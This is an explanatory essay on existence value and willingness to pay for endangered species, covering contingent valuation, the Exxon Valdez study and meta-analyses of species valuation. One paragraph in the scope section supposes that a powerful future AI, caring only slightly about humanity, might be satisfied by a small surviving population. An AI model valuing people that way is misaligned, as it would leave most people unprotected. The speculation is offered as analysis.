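# Existence value, willingness to pay and scope insensitivity toward endangered species

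## Willingness to pay, existence value and scope: the basic terms

Existence value is the value a person places on something existing, apart from any use they or others make of it. The economist John Krutilla brought the idea into his field in 1967, and it applies above all to places and animals that most people will never encounter. Whales are a good example. Wallmo and Lew, in *Public Willingness to Pay for Recovering and Downlisting Threatened and Endangered Marine Species* (2012), reported a survey of 8,476 American households about eight marine species. On average, a household would pay about $73 a year for ten years to bring about the recovery of the North Pacific right whale. Few of those households can expect to see one. (The figure mixes existence value with the pleasure of watching whales, so existence alone is presumably worth somewhat less.)

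About 81 per cent of the respondents said that protecting endangered species was important to them. Yet $73 is roughly 0.1 per cent of a typical annual income in the sample, and people sometimes offer almost the same sum regardless of how much it would protect. In a well-known survey, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. This may be a mistake or a reasonable way to care about a species, depending partly on what such surveys measure.

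### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a change, leaving them no worse off than before. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, a handbook chapter on the main survey method in this field, define it by comparing two situations. Let q₀ stand for the whales as they are now, endangered, and q₁ for the whales recovered. Let y be a household's income, and let v(q, y) be how well off the household is with the whales in state q and income y. Then WTP is the payment that solves

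v(q₁, y − WTP) = v(q₀, y)

On the right-hand side, the household keeps its money and the whales stay endangered. On the left-hand side, the whales recover and the household pays exactly enough to cancel its gain from the recovery. It would be better off if it paid any less, so WTP is the most the household would pay, although it would prefer to pay nothing.

Willingness to accept (WTA) turns the question round. It is the least a person would take in exchange for going without the improvement:

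v(q₁, y) = v(q₀, y + WTA)

Economists expect WTP and WTA to be close when the sums are small and the good has substitutes, according to *Analyzing Benefits* (2024), part of the guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In practice they often differ widely. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method* reports that a 2002 review of 45 studies by Horowitz and McConnell found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average, and about ten times for public and other nonmarket goods. Part of the reason may be that a whale species has few substitutes, so a modest sum would not make up for its extinction. People may also weigh losses more heavily than gains. In addition, people cannot pay more than they have, but they can demand any amount.

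That ceiling is one reason researchers tend to ask for WTP. It also means that the small figures measure what people would give up. Someone who would pay only $73 to save the whales might refuse $700 to accept their loss. A low figure can also reflect a low income rather than little concern.

### Why existence value leaves so little trace in markets

Economists generally prefer to infer what people value from their actual choices, because people have to give something up to make them. Revealed preference methods estimate WTP from these choices, such as the petrol and time a birdwatcher spends getting to a marsh, or the extra that buyers pay for a house beside clean water. Stated preference methods rely on what people say they would choose in a hypothetical situation.

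They work well enough for use value, which comes from watching, catching, eating or otherwise using a thing. They mostly fail for nonuse value, the wider class that usually takes in existence value and the wish to leave something to later generations. Carson and Hanemann show why with a short piece of algebra. Write x for everything a household buys, and suppose that its wellbeing has the form

u = T[φ(x), q]

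Here φ(x) is a score for the basket of purchases, and T combines that score with the state of the whales, q. Whatever q is, the household does best by picking the affordable basket with the highest φ(x). If the whales died out, the household would be worse off, perhaps much worse off, but it would still buy the same basket. For a household that also goes whale-watching, the score becomes φ(x, q), and its spending on tickets and travel gives evidence of the value it gets from whale-watching, but not of the rest of the value it places on whales.

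The algebra describes a pure case; real people who care about whales join charities, so some trace remains. But donations are a poor gauge of WTP, because the survival of a species is a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Suppose three neighbours value the whales' survival at $5, $10 and $30. Saving the whales is worth $45 to them together, since each gets the whole benefit. A sandwich they valued at the same sums would be worth $30 at most, because only one of them could eat it. The whales also survive for a neighbour who paid nothing, so each can hope that the other two will pay. The economist Paul Samuelson saw the same temptation in questionnaires, writing in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals."

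Researchers ask people what they would pay anyway, because they have no alternative. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017), Johnston and colleagues call stated preference methods the only available way to estimate nonuse values, and the EPA agrees.

In the agency's work on a 2010 plan to clean up the Chesapeake Bay, economists used market and travel data to estimate yearly gains of $14 million to $56 million for owners of property near the water, about $14 million for seafood consumers, $6 million to $68 million for anglers and $120 million to $321 million for other recreation. These estimates overlap, so they can't strictly be added, but even their highest figures total less than $500 million. A stated preference survey, which also covered nonuse value, gave $4.5 billion to $7.8 billion. Some of the gap arises because the survey also included lakes elsewhere in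 the Bay's watershed. The rest could be genuine nonuse value or exaggeration. There is no market figure for nonuse value to check the survey against, which is also why the survey was needed.

People may well overstate what they would pay. The gap between what they say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real is called hypothetical bias. It is the main disadvantage of stated preference methods, according to *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods* (2026), from the European marine research project MARBEFES. In a 1997 review that the OECD cites, Foster and colleagues found that stated sums were mostly 1.3 to 14 times the real ones. The real payments were typically voluntary, though, so free riding (leaving the bill to others) would have held them down too.

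### A contingent valuation survey, step by step

Contingent valuation is a survey method in which researchers describe a policy and its cost to respondents and ask whether, or how much, they would pay. The value is "contingent" on the details of the imagined market. A government agency might use the method to estimate what the recovery of a whale population is worth to households.

The survey opens with questions about what the respondent knows and thinks about whales, then presents the scenario. The scenario describes how the whales are faring, what will happen to them if nothing changes, what the programme would do (slower shipping, for example, and fishing gear that entangles fewer animals) and what state the population would be in after fifty years. If respondents cannot tell what the programme would achieve, they will assume an outcome of their own, and the researcher will not know what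 they valued. The EPA advises asking about a species' survival rather than its habitat, if survival is what people care about, because respondents are unlikely to know how habitat affects survival. A good scenario also reminds people that their budget is limited and that other species need money too.

The scenario includes a payment vehicle, the means by which the household would pay. In this example, it is a one-off addition to income tax. If it were a donation, a respondent who wants the whales saved could promise a generous sum in the hope of getting the programme started, then decide later whether to give. Champ and colleagues tested this in 2002 with a plan for open space in Boulder County, Colorado. The OECD reports that WTP was significantly lower when the payment was a tax than when it was a voluntary contribution. But a tax also causes problems, because some people refuse to pay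 it on principle.

The survey then asks respondents whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household $30. Deciding whether to accept a stated price is a more familiar task than naming the largest sum one would pay. Few people have such a number ready, and asking for it produces many blanks and zeros. The vote also gives people less reason to misreport. If respondents believe that it may count, they do best by voting yes if the programme is worth more than $30 to them and no if it is worth less. The drawback is that a yes at $30 shows only that the person's WTP is at least $30.

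To get round this, the researchers assign different prices at random to different respondents. Here are some invented votes:

| Cost to the household | Share voting yes |
|---|---|
| $10 | 70% |
| $30 | 50% |
| $100 | 20% |

Because prices are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, and the vote shares can be treated as points on a single curve. The votes imply that 30 per cent of households value the programme at less than $10, 20 per cent at between $10 and $30, 30 per cent at between $30 and $100, and the remaining 20 per cent at $100 or more. The median WTP is therefore $30, since half of all households would pay that much. Carson and Hanemann point out that the median amounts to a majority vote. Here, the programme would win a referendum at a tax somewhat below $30 and lose at one somewhat above it.

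The mean is harder to estimate. Counting every household at the bottom of its range gives 0.2 × $10 + 0.3 × $30 + 0.2 × $100, or $31, which is only a minimum. If the top fifth would pay $500 each, which the votes don't rule out, the minimum rises to $111, while the median stays the same. Economists multiply the mean by the number of households when they compare a programme's total benefits with its total costs, so the result can depend on the few households willing to pay the most, about whom the survey gives the least information.

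The questionnaire ends with questions about the respondent's circumstances and reasons. The reasons matter because someone may say no to protest against taxes, not because they place little value on whales. In Wallmo and Lew's survey, about 18 per cent of respondents turned down extra protection every time and gave a reason of that sort. Wallmo and Lew excluded them, along with the roughly 4 per cent who had no confidence in their own answers, and analysed the remaining 6,629. These exclusions are defensible, but they probably raise the average willingness to pay, since some people who object to paying in a survey would also object to a real bill.

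Their survey was a choice experiment, in which each question offers several packages that differ in cost and several other features, and the respondent picks the best. Researchers use many of these choices to estimate how much money offsets a change in each feature, whereas they use a contingent valuation vote to value the programme as a whole.

### What "scope" can mean

A scope test checks whether WTP is higher when the survey offers more of the good. Scope insensitivity means that WTP changes little or not at all with the quantity. For endangered species, "more" can mean more individuals of one species, more species, or a higher probability that a species survives.

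Saving more animals does not always affect whether a species survives. Saving 2,000 birds out of many millions makes no difference to the species' survival, while saving 2,000 of the last 3,000 may decide it. A respondent who cares only that the species exists has good reason to pay in the second case and almost none in the first.

Someone who values the existence of each species would normally pay more to protect ten than to protect one, though not ten times as much, because the money comes out of the same income and the tenth species may matter less once the other nine are safe. Wallmo and Lew's figures for the recovery of the eight species they studied add up to about $456 a year per household, but they caution that such sums hold for no more than three species, the most that any respondent saw together.

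The sharpest prediction concerns probability. If the sums are small relative to a household's income, a ten-point cut in the risk of extinction should be worth about twice as much as a five-point cut. People find this kind of reasoning difficult even when their own lives are at stake. In a 2004 study, Alberini and colleagues asked Canadians what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying over ten years. The OECD reports that the median among respondents who felt less sure of their answers was $136 for a reduction of 1 in 1,000 and $268 for one of 5 in 1,000, about twice as much for five times the reduction. The medians for more confident respondents were closer to proportional, at $126 and $414.

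Surveys can also mix these quantities. Wallmo and Lew described outcomes by legal status, and households said they would pay $73 a year for the full recovery of the North Pacific right whale and $42 for a move from "endangered" to "threatened". The offers rose with the size of the improvement, but a better legal status implies both more whales and a safer future for the species, so we can't tell from the difference whether households had the extra whales or the added safety in mind.

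The pattern interests people who ask how a very powerful agent, such as a future AI system, would act if it cared only slightly about others. Such an agent might give up a tiny share of its vast resources for humanity's sake, and that share could be ample. But if its concern worked like existence value, a small surviving population might satisfy it as fully as eight billion people would.

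## Existence value: origin and disputed meaning

### The dispute Krutilla was answering

Until the 1960s, most economists treated a love of wild places as outside their subject. This put them on one side of an old American dispute, which *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) traces to Gifford Pinchot and John Muir. Pinchot, who ran the federal forestry service, wanted the country to manage its land and timber for the greatest number of people. Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, thought wilderness sacred. When someone asked him what rattlesnakes were good for, he replied that they were "good for themselves". The two fell out over sheep grazing on federal land, and later had their last major fight over Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite that San Francisco wanted to dam for its water supply. Pinchot admitted that the valley was beautiful, but he considered feelings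 about its beauty a private matter with no place in a public decision, and the city built the dam.

Aldo Leopold, a forester who later taught in a department of agricultural economics, saw that this attitude led people to invent uses for endangered species that had no economic value. Ornithologists had once defended songbirds by claiming, on shaky evidence, that insects would eat everyone up without them. Leopold doubted that people could sell, eat or otherwise profit from more than 5 per cent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals, and he concluded that conservation needed an ethic that went beyond economics.

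John Krutilla admired Leopold but drew the opposite conclusion. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein had compared rival dam schemes for Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, by their power, flood control and navigation. As was usual, they left the canyon's wildness out of the efficiency calculation. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), Krutilla argued that this kind of accounting was biased. A canyon can hold a reservoir or stay wild, but not both. Damming it therefore costs whatever people would have given to keep it wild, just as keeping it wild costs the electricity. Counting only the electricity favours the dam. This holds whether people want to raft the canyon or simply want it to exist.

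Krutilla described the survival of such places as part of many people's real income, meaning what their money and circumstances give them. On this view, someone who cares about a species becomes poorer on learning that it has died out, even if their salary is unchanged. He wrote of "acute distress and a sense of genuine relative impoverishment". He also expected the benefits of preservation to grow, because technology keeps providing substitutes for timber and ore but cannot produce another canyon. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, credited him with first drawing economists' attention to extinction.

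This included Muir's values in the calculation, though on terms he might have disliked. He thought the rattlesnake was good for itself. In Krutilla's accounts, it is worth whatever people would give up for it, which could be nothing.

### Existence value in court

The idea stayed fairly obscure until large sums depended on it. American law lets governments, acting as trustees for the public, claim damages from polluters who harm natural resources. The Department of the Interior's 1986 rules for these claims covered lost passive-use value (another name for nonuse value) but ranked contingent valuation last among the methods for measuring damage. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court held that trustees could recover passive-use losses if they could measure them reliably. It also found that the department had not justified this ranking.

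That same year the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Alaska sued, and hired a team of economists and survey researchers to estimate what the public had lost. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) spent 18 months developing the questionnaire for *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. Their interviewers then completed 1,043 interviews in homes outside Alaska, so the answers reflect almost entirely nonuse value.

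Interviewers described the damage and told respondents that a similar spill would almost certainly happen within ten years without action. Under the proposed plan, two Coast Guard ships would prevent it by escorting each tanker through the Sound, and every household would pay a one-off federal tax towards the cost. At $10, 67 per cent of respondents said they would vote for the plan. The share was 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. Interviewers then asked each respondent about a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. The median WTP was $31, and multiplying it by roughly 91 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion.

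When a decision could go either way, the team chose the option likely to give the lower figure. Interviewers showed no pictures of oiled birds, and the analysts counted "not sure" as a no. Using the median was also a cautious choice. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) used the mean instead in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, and got $4.87 billion on the most cautious assumption and $7.19 billion from a fitted curve.

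The best-known estimate in the literature on existence value measures what households would pay to prevent temporary harm to a place and its animals, not the extinction of a species. Interviewers told respondents that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction and that the populations should recover within three to five years. Someone who cared only about the continued existence of murres, the seabirds that died in the greatest numbers, had no reason to pay anything.

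Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on cleanup and restoration, but it continued to contest contingent valuation. The economist Alan Randall, writing in Choices (1993), noted that Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute had commissioned a consulting firm to produce studies of the method. Exxon also sponsored the conference behind Hausman's *Contingent Valuation: A Critical Assessment* (1993). Randall thought the critics had a hard case to make. He argued that passive-use losses should count in principle, because people have lost something they valued, and that the only reason to leave them out is that surveys may measure them badly. Leaving them out values them at zero, which would be a better estimate than a survey's only if the survey were very bad.

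The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write damage rules under a new oil pollution law, asked six experts to settle the matter. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired the panel. Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had advised the Alaska team, while some of the critics had ties to the other side of the dispute. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that a well-conducted survey could give a court a sound starting point for calculating damages.

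The panel attached strict conditions. Researchers should normally interview people in person, put the question as a vote on a stated tax, describe the programme accurately, and remind respondents of their budgets and of similar resources that remain undamaged. Until the government had built up a set of trustworthy reference surveys, a survey's designers had to prove it reliable. The panel would reject a survey if many people declined to answer, if respondents misunderstood the task or disbelieved the scenario, or if their answers varied too little with the scale of the damage. It expected even good surveys to overstate WTP, so it wanted cautious designs and left the final figure to judges and juries. Alaska's survey already met most of these conditions, although the panel thought its designers had not sufficiently tested whether respondents believed what they heard about the Sound's recovery.

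### What people may be paying for

The panel assumed that passive-use losses are real losses. Whether they are depends partly on people's motives, which a vote does not reveal. Suppose Ruth, Omar, Carla and David each vote to pay $30 to help the right whale recover, and none of them expects to see one. Ruth wants her grandchildren to live in a world with whales, which economists call a bequest motive. Omar is thinking of people alive now who love whale-watching. Carla is upset that whales drown in fishing gear. David believes that the species has value in itself, and that its extinction would be a loss even if no one noticed.

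Crowards (1997), in *Nonuse Values and the Environment*, treats motives like Ruth's and Omar's as sources of nonuse value, because the person who pays makes no use of the whales. Aldred (1994), in *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, objects that both motives depend on somebody else's use. Ruth's grandchildren must get something from the whales, because if each generation values them only for its own grandchildren's sake, nobody ever benefits. If Omar cares only about whether the whale-watchers are happy, he should be content for the whales to vanish as long as the whale-watchers never find out.

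Of the remaining two, Carla cares about individual animals. She might prefer a smaller population that avoids the nets to a larger one that keeps getting caught, and she would have had good reason to vote for the escort ships in Alaska. David might have seen no need for them, since no species was in danger. He holds existence value in the narrow sense, which need not rise with the number of whales. Crowards cites an argument by Brookshire, Eubanks and Sorg that this value depends on whether a species is under threat and may not change with population size above some safe threshold.

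None of these $30 votes measures what the whales have at stake. Carla's vote shows how much she would give up to stop the drownings. If she gets a pay rise, she may offer more, but drowning is no worse for the whale. A species that nobody has heard of receives no offers, however much its members suffer. *Passive Use*, by the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council, which oversees the restoration of the Sound, ties both injuries to passive use and recovery from them to the public's perception of the damaged resources. So in principle, good publicity could restore passive use while the otters were still dying.

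### Whether it measures welfare

It also isn't clear that David gets anything for his $30. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where a person is better off when someone else does well, from commitment, where a person does what they think is right even though they expect another available choice to leave them better off. The philosopher Mark Sagoff drew a related distinction between the consumer, who looks after personal wants, and the citizen, who asks what would be good for the community. If David votes as a committed citizen, his $30 reflects a moral judgement, and an economist would be wrong to count it as a gain in his welfare.

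Brookshire and his colleagues accepted that people act on commitment and concluded that cost-benefit analysis should exclude sums offered for that reason, because they saw its purpose as comparing gains and losses in welfare. Mitchell and Carson, two members of the Alaska team, replied in 1989 that people get satisfaction from following their principles, so such payments are self-interested.

Aldred rejects both positions. Mitchell and Carson's reply works only if "satisfaction" just means getting what one chose, which makes the reply true by definition. If the word has its ordinary sense, the reply fails, because people can get what they want without being any better off. For example, David may want right whales to survive long after his death. If they do, his wish comes true, but his life has not gone better in any way he could notice.

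Aldred argues against Brookshire that economists define efficiency by people's preferences, and that a preference based on commitment is still a preference. If analysts discarded every choice that failed to improve the chooser's welfare, they would also lose much of use value, since people often buy things that do them no good. He would define existence value as the value a person assigns to something beyond any effect it has on their own welfare.

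This solution is tidy, but it changes what v(q, y) means. The usual definition of WTP uses it to represent how well off someone is, but for David it can only describe how he ranks the outcomes when he chooses between them. If he pays his maximum and the whales recover, he is $30 poorer with no compensating gain in welfare. His $30 and a whale-watcher's $30 are the same amount but measure different things, and Aldred accepts that they are incommensurable.

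Crowards favours keeping the two apart through a "safe minimum standard". Society would set certain limits on ethical grounds, such as keeping a species above the level at which it might die out, and use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the remaining options. This avoids pricing David's convictions, but it leaves open how much a society should spend to meet the standard.

The dispute hardly affects predictions of what David would give up, because he votes for the $30 tax either way. It matters a great deal for compensation, because if the whales die out, a $30 cheque does not make up for a loss that he never suffered in his own life.

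### Double counting

A different problem arises with Omar. In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, a chapter of Hausman's volume, the economist Paul Milgrom warned that adding altruists' values to everyone else's can count the same benefit twice. Suppose that Omar has no interest in whales but is fond of Ben, a keen whale-watcher. Crowards writes this kind of altruism as

U(Omar) = f[x(Omar), U(Ben)]

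where x(Omar) is what Omar has for himself and U(Ben) is Ben's wellbeing, whatever its source. A whale programme would cost Ben $50 in tax and Omar nothing. Ben values it at $40. Omar would give $15 for Ben to have that $40 benefit. Benefits of $55 exceed costs of $50, so the programme appears worthwhile. Yet Ben ends up $10 worse off, and Omar, who wanted him to be better off, is disappointed too. Omar's $15 took account of Ben's pleasure and ignored his tax bill.

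The result changes if Omar specifically wants Ben to have whales to watch, whatever Ben thinks of the price. Economists call this paternalistic altruism. Omar's $15 then counts as a separate benefit. He could give Ben $12 towards the tax, which would leave Ben $2 better off and Omar $3 better off.

Altruists who care about each other's wellbeing create a further complication, which Crowards calls a "benevolence loop". If Ruth and Omar each gain half a unit of wellbeing whenever the other gains one, then a single unit for Ruth gives Omar a half, which gives Ruth another quarter, and so on, until the original unit has become two units between them. If each gained a full unit from the other's unit, the total would grow without limit.

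The objection is sound, but it applies to only part of nonuse value. It does not apply to Carla or David, because the accounts have no separate entry for the whales that could be counted twice. It also does not always apply to Omar, because the interviewers in the Alaska survey told respondents that everyone would bear part of the cost. A thoughtful altruist could therefore have allowed for other people's taxes before voting.

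### Whether it has any limit

In 1992 Rosenthal and Nelson worried that the range of possible existence values "may well be limitless". People can care about the existence of almost anything, including family farms and other people's jobs. If the government counts what strangers would pay to keep whales, it should arguably also count what they would pay to keep a fishing fleet whose nets entangle whales.

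Raymond Kopp, another member of the Alaska team, had suggested in 1991 that governments already take such values into account implicitly when they subsidise farmers and local neighbourhoods. That makes the practice less novel but doesn't limit it. Crowards also reports Randall's argument, made the same year, that losing a little of something abundant, or of something with many substitutes, hardly harms people, so large existence values should attach mainly to rare and irreplaceable things. This puts some limit on the sums, but not on the range of things that people might care about.

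Arrow and colleagues pointed out that a household might say it would pay $50, or even $5, to prevent one kind of environmental damage, but paying that much to prevent each kind could exceed its income. The problem comes mostly from adding up answers to separate surveys, each of which presented its own cause as if it were the only one.

Economists also disagree about whether people value species they have never heard of. Randall suggested that they do not. Bishop and Welsh replied that people may not know of a species only because they have had no occasion to learn about it. But a survey that tells people about an obscure beetle and then asks what they would pay for it partly creates the concern it measures.

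The lack of a clear limit matters more for regulation than for oil spills, because people who did nothing wrong may have to pay. Exxon had spilled the oil, but a fishing crew may have to buy new gear because distant households value knowing that whales are safe.

### People who refuse to trade

All of this assumes that people would accept some exchange between whales and money. Some would not, and would tell an interviewer that no payment could make up for the right whale's extinction. The equation that defines WTA has no solution for these people.

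Economists call the extreme case a lexicographic preference, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. Someone with such a preference for whales would give up any amount of income to improve the species' prospects even slightly. Hardly anyone behaves this way, and it is more plausible that a person would refuse any bribe to let the whales die out, yet give only $20 a year to protect them. Similarly, parents who would not sell a child at any price still buy the second-safest car.

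Aldred, drawing on the philosopher Isaac Levi, adds that people can make such choices without having settled how the two things compare. If someone who thinks whales are beyond price votes yes at $30 and no at $60, the votes may reflect a value the person formed during the interview rather than one held beforehand.

Surveys are poorly suited to detecting people like this. The highest price quoted in the Alaska study was $250, which exceeds 2 per cent of income only for households living on less than $12,500 a year. Only 3 of the 1,043 respondents voted yes at a price above 2 per cent of their income, but this is weak evidence that almost nobody put the Sound beyond price. Carson and colleagues estimated that just under 9 per cent would have paid more than $250, and the interviewers did not ask how much more.

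The low answers are also hard to interpret. About 29 per cent of respondents would apparently have paid less than $5. Some of them presumably didn't care, some doubted that the escort ships would work, and some thought that the oil companies should pay. That last objection is about who should pay, and doesn't necessarily imply an objection to pricing nature. About 18 per cent of all respondents raised it unprompted, and more than a quarter of those still voted yes at one of the prices. The 29 per cent would include anyone who voted no because it seemed wrong to put a price on the birds, along with anyone who didn't care whether the birds lived.

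## How much people say they would pay to protect an endangered species

The *Exxon Valdez* survey concerned a single accident, but economists have also run dozens of surveys about individual species, from whales and wolves to a small fish called the striped shiner. Several teams have pooled the results to see how much a typical household says it would pay and what raises or lowers that amount.

### How a meta-regression works

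A meta-regression treats each published estimate as one data point. Researchers collect the estimates, convert them to dollars of the same year, and record the features of each survey. They then fit an equation such as

ln(WTP) = a + b × ln(change in population) + c × visitor + d × charismatic + … + error

Here "visitor" equals 1 for surveys of people visiting the animal's habitat and 0 for surveys of households in general. Each coefficient estimates how WTP varies with one feature when the others stay the same. Because the equation uses logarithms, b is an elasticity, the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent increase in the size of the population change. Visitors offer e^c times as much as households in general, so if c is 0.7, they offer about twice as much.

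Loomis and White published the first meta-regression on endangered species in 1996, using 38 estimates from 20 American studies. The estimates ranged from $6 per household per year for the striped shiner to $95 for the northern spotted owl and its old-growth forest, in 1993 dollars (Pandit, Subroy and colleagues, 2015, *A review of non-market valuation studies of threatened species and ecological communities*). *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) brought the total to 67 estimates from 31 studies.

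Later analyses included studies from outside the United States. *Deriving a Benefit Transfer Function for Threatened and Endangered Species* (Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues, 2018) used about 85 estimates from 52 studies in richer and poorer countries. *The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019) used 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries. These datasets overlap, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent datasets would be.

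They also cover a fairly narrow range of animals. Of the 76 studies that Pandit and colleagues reviewed, 42 valued mammals and 26 valued birds. Only one valued an insect, the monarch butterfly.

### Typical sums

The table gives some of Richardson and Loomis's averages, in 2006 dollars. The last column compares them with an annual household income of $50,000, which was close to the American median at the time.

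| Species | WTP per household | Share of one year's income |
|---|---|---|
| *Paid every year* | | |
| Striped shiner | $8 | 0.02% |
| Gray whale | $35 | 0.07% |
| Bald eagle | $39 | 0.08% |
| Spotted owl | $65 | 0.13% |
| Salmon and steelhead | $81 | 0.16% |
| *Paid once* | | |
| Wolf | $61 | 0.12% |
| Monk seal | $166 | 0.33% |
| Humpback whale | $240 | 0.48% |
| Bald eagle | $297 | 0.59% |

The averages for the shiner, the monk seal and the humpback each come from only one estimate. The annual figure for the eagles comes from households considering the loss of the eagles, while the one-off figure comes from visitors in Washington State considering a 300 per cent increase in eagle numbers, so the two differ in more than the timing of the payment.

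Subroy and colleagues converted both kinds of payment to present values so that they could be compared. A present value is what a series of payments is worth today, with later payments counting for less. The average was $414 per household in total, in 2016 dollars, which is equivalent to about $21 a year for ever at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Values ranged from $1 to $4,400, according to *The worth of wildlife* (2019), a post by one of the study's authors on the blog Pannell Discussions. By the same method, the $73 a year for ten years that Wallmo and Lew's respondents would pay for the right whale has a present value of roughly $620 at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

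Most of these figures combine existence value with the pleasure of seeing the animals. Nobel, Lizin and colleagues (2020), in *Are biodiversity losses valued differently when they are caused by human activities*, tried to isolate nonuse value using 159 estimates from 62 publications. The amounts were not much smaller, averaging $38 in surveys about mammals and $56 in surveys about birds. These averages include both annual and one-off payments.

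Nobel and colleagues also predicted that people would pay between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of GDP per head each year to avoid human-caused biodiversity loss. In a country with a GDP of $50,000 per head, that is $100 to $200. In most of the surveys behind this figure, people valued a habitat, such as a forest or wetland, rather than one species. On a rough comparison, people seem to offer only a few times as much for a whole habitat as for one well-liked animal species in it.

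The amount a household says it would pay to protect one species is small when a survey asks about that species alone. Asking about it alone probably raises the figure, as Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues note that such surveys produce higher willingness to pay than those which place the species in a broader setting. Small household amounts can still add up to a large total across a whole population. Zander and colleagues, quoted in Pannell Discussions (2022), found that the hypothetical sums Australians offered came to many times the cost of conserving all the country's threatened species.

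### Charisma and threat

Conservationists call a species charismatic if it has wide popular appeal, as elephants, pandas and whales do. In Subroy and colleagues' data, average WTP was $572 for charismatic species and $106 for others. Richardson and Loomis estimated that charisma raises WTP by 115 to 180 per cent, depending on the equation. Martín-López, Montes and Benayas (2008), in *Economic Valuation of Biodiversity Conservation*, reviewed 60 papers and found that a species' human-like traits and relevance to people influenced WTP more than scientific considerations did.

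The size of charisma's effect on willingness to pay is less certain than its direction. Almost all the uncharismatic species in Richardson and Loomis's data were fish, so their regression could hardly separate the effect of being charismatic from the effect of not being a fish. When they included every variable in a linear equation, charisma had no detectable effect.

An Australian choice experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a species' charisma from that of its familiarity. Subroy (2020), in *Using non-market valuation and cost-benefit analysis to prioritise introduced predator control strategies*, asked people about two marsupials that foxes and feral cats are wiping out in a Western Australian woodland. Households would pay 66 Australian cents a year for five years for each additional numbat, but only 3 cents for each additional woylie, although the woylie is classified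 as more endangered. About 90 per cent of respondents had heard of the numbat, the state's animal emblem, compared with 51 per cent for the woylie.

Respondents may have cared about the two species roughly equally, and valued an extra numbat more than an extra woylie because there were fewer numbats rather than because numbats are more charismatic. There were only about 100 numbats and 2,500 woylies, so one more animal was a 1 per cent increase for numbats and a 0.04 per cent increase for woylies. Respondents valued a 1 per cent increase at 66 cents for numbats and about 75 cents for woylies.

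The evidence is mixed on whether threat status affects willingness to pay. Subroy and colleagues found significantly higher willingness to pay for threatened species. Richardson and Loomis found no significant difference between threatened and endangered species, though only a little over half of their studies had told respondents how endangered the species was.

Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues examined threat and charisma together. People said they would pay about twice as much to protect charismatic species, whether threatened or endangered, as uncharismatic species in the less serious "threatened" category. They would pay about three times as much for uncharismatic endangered species. Threat may matter mainly for uncharismatic animals. But the uncharismatic threatened group contained only four animals (two fish, a water vole and a giant earthworm), and the uncharismatic endangered group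 only seven. With groups this small, it would be rash to conclude that people would pay more to protect the Riverside fairy shrimp, one of those seven, than the giant panda.

The cause of the threat may matter too. Nobel and colleagues' predictions were only about half as high for losses that humans did not cause, at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of GDP per head. If that difference is real, people are paying partly to right a wrong, not only for the animals' survival. But only 17 of the 159 estimates involved purely natural threats.

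### Who answers, and how they pay

Visitors say they would pay more than residents, presumably because they also enjoy seeing the animals. Amuakwa-Mensah and colleagues' equation predicts that a visitor in a rich country would pay $149 a year into a trust fund for an endangered bald eagle population, and a resident would pay $60. The resident's figure is the better guide to existence value, although some residents also watch eagles.

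People offer more when asked to pay once than when asked to pay every year, but the gap is surprisingly small. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a promise to pay $35 every year for ever is worth $700, so one-off offers should be many times larger than annual ones. Richardson and Loomis found that they were only about $50 larger. In Nobel and colleagues' regressions, annual offers were between a third and a little over half of one-off offers, so annual payments would overtake the single sum within four years. Some respondents may doubt that they would really have to keep paying. Others may name an amount that feels right for a good cause and give little thought to how often they would pay it.

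The amount people say they would pay also depends on how the survey is conducted, even though this doesn't change what happens to the animal. Pandit and colleagues cite a Canadian survey on woodland caribou in which people offered $18 a year when asked to name a sum, and $40 when they answered yes or no to a stated price. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the gap was much smaller, at $14 and $17. Richardson and Loomis found that postal surveys gave less than half the WTP of telephone and face-to-face surveys, other things being equal.

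### The size of the population change

Richardson and Loomis's logarithmic equations give elasticities of 0.87 and 0.95 for WTP with respect to the size of the population change. Taken at face value, these imply that doubling the change raises WTP by 83 to 93 per cent. That would be hard to reconcile with people offering about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

There are good reasons to doubt this elasticity. Most of the 67 estimates concern a change of exactly 100 per cent, usually avoiding a complete loss, so they can't show how WTP varies with the size of the change. The elasticity therefore depends on the few surveys that used other amounts, and those surveys also differed in many other ways. In one, Washington households offered $147 to $311 a year for 50 per cent increases in fish populations. In another, households offered less, $80 to $98, for a 600 per cent increase in salmon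 and steelhead on a single river.

The regression does not lead to this conclusion because its equations include a separate variable for choice experiments, which multiplies WTP by about 14 to 16. That is a large effect to attribute to the style of a questionnaire. The first survey was the only choice experiment in the data, so the variable also captures everything else unusual about that survey, including the people it sampled and the fish it described.

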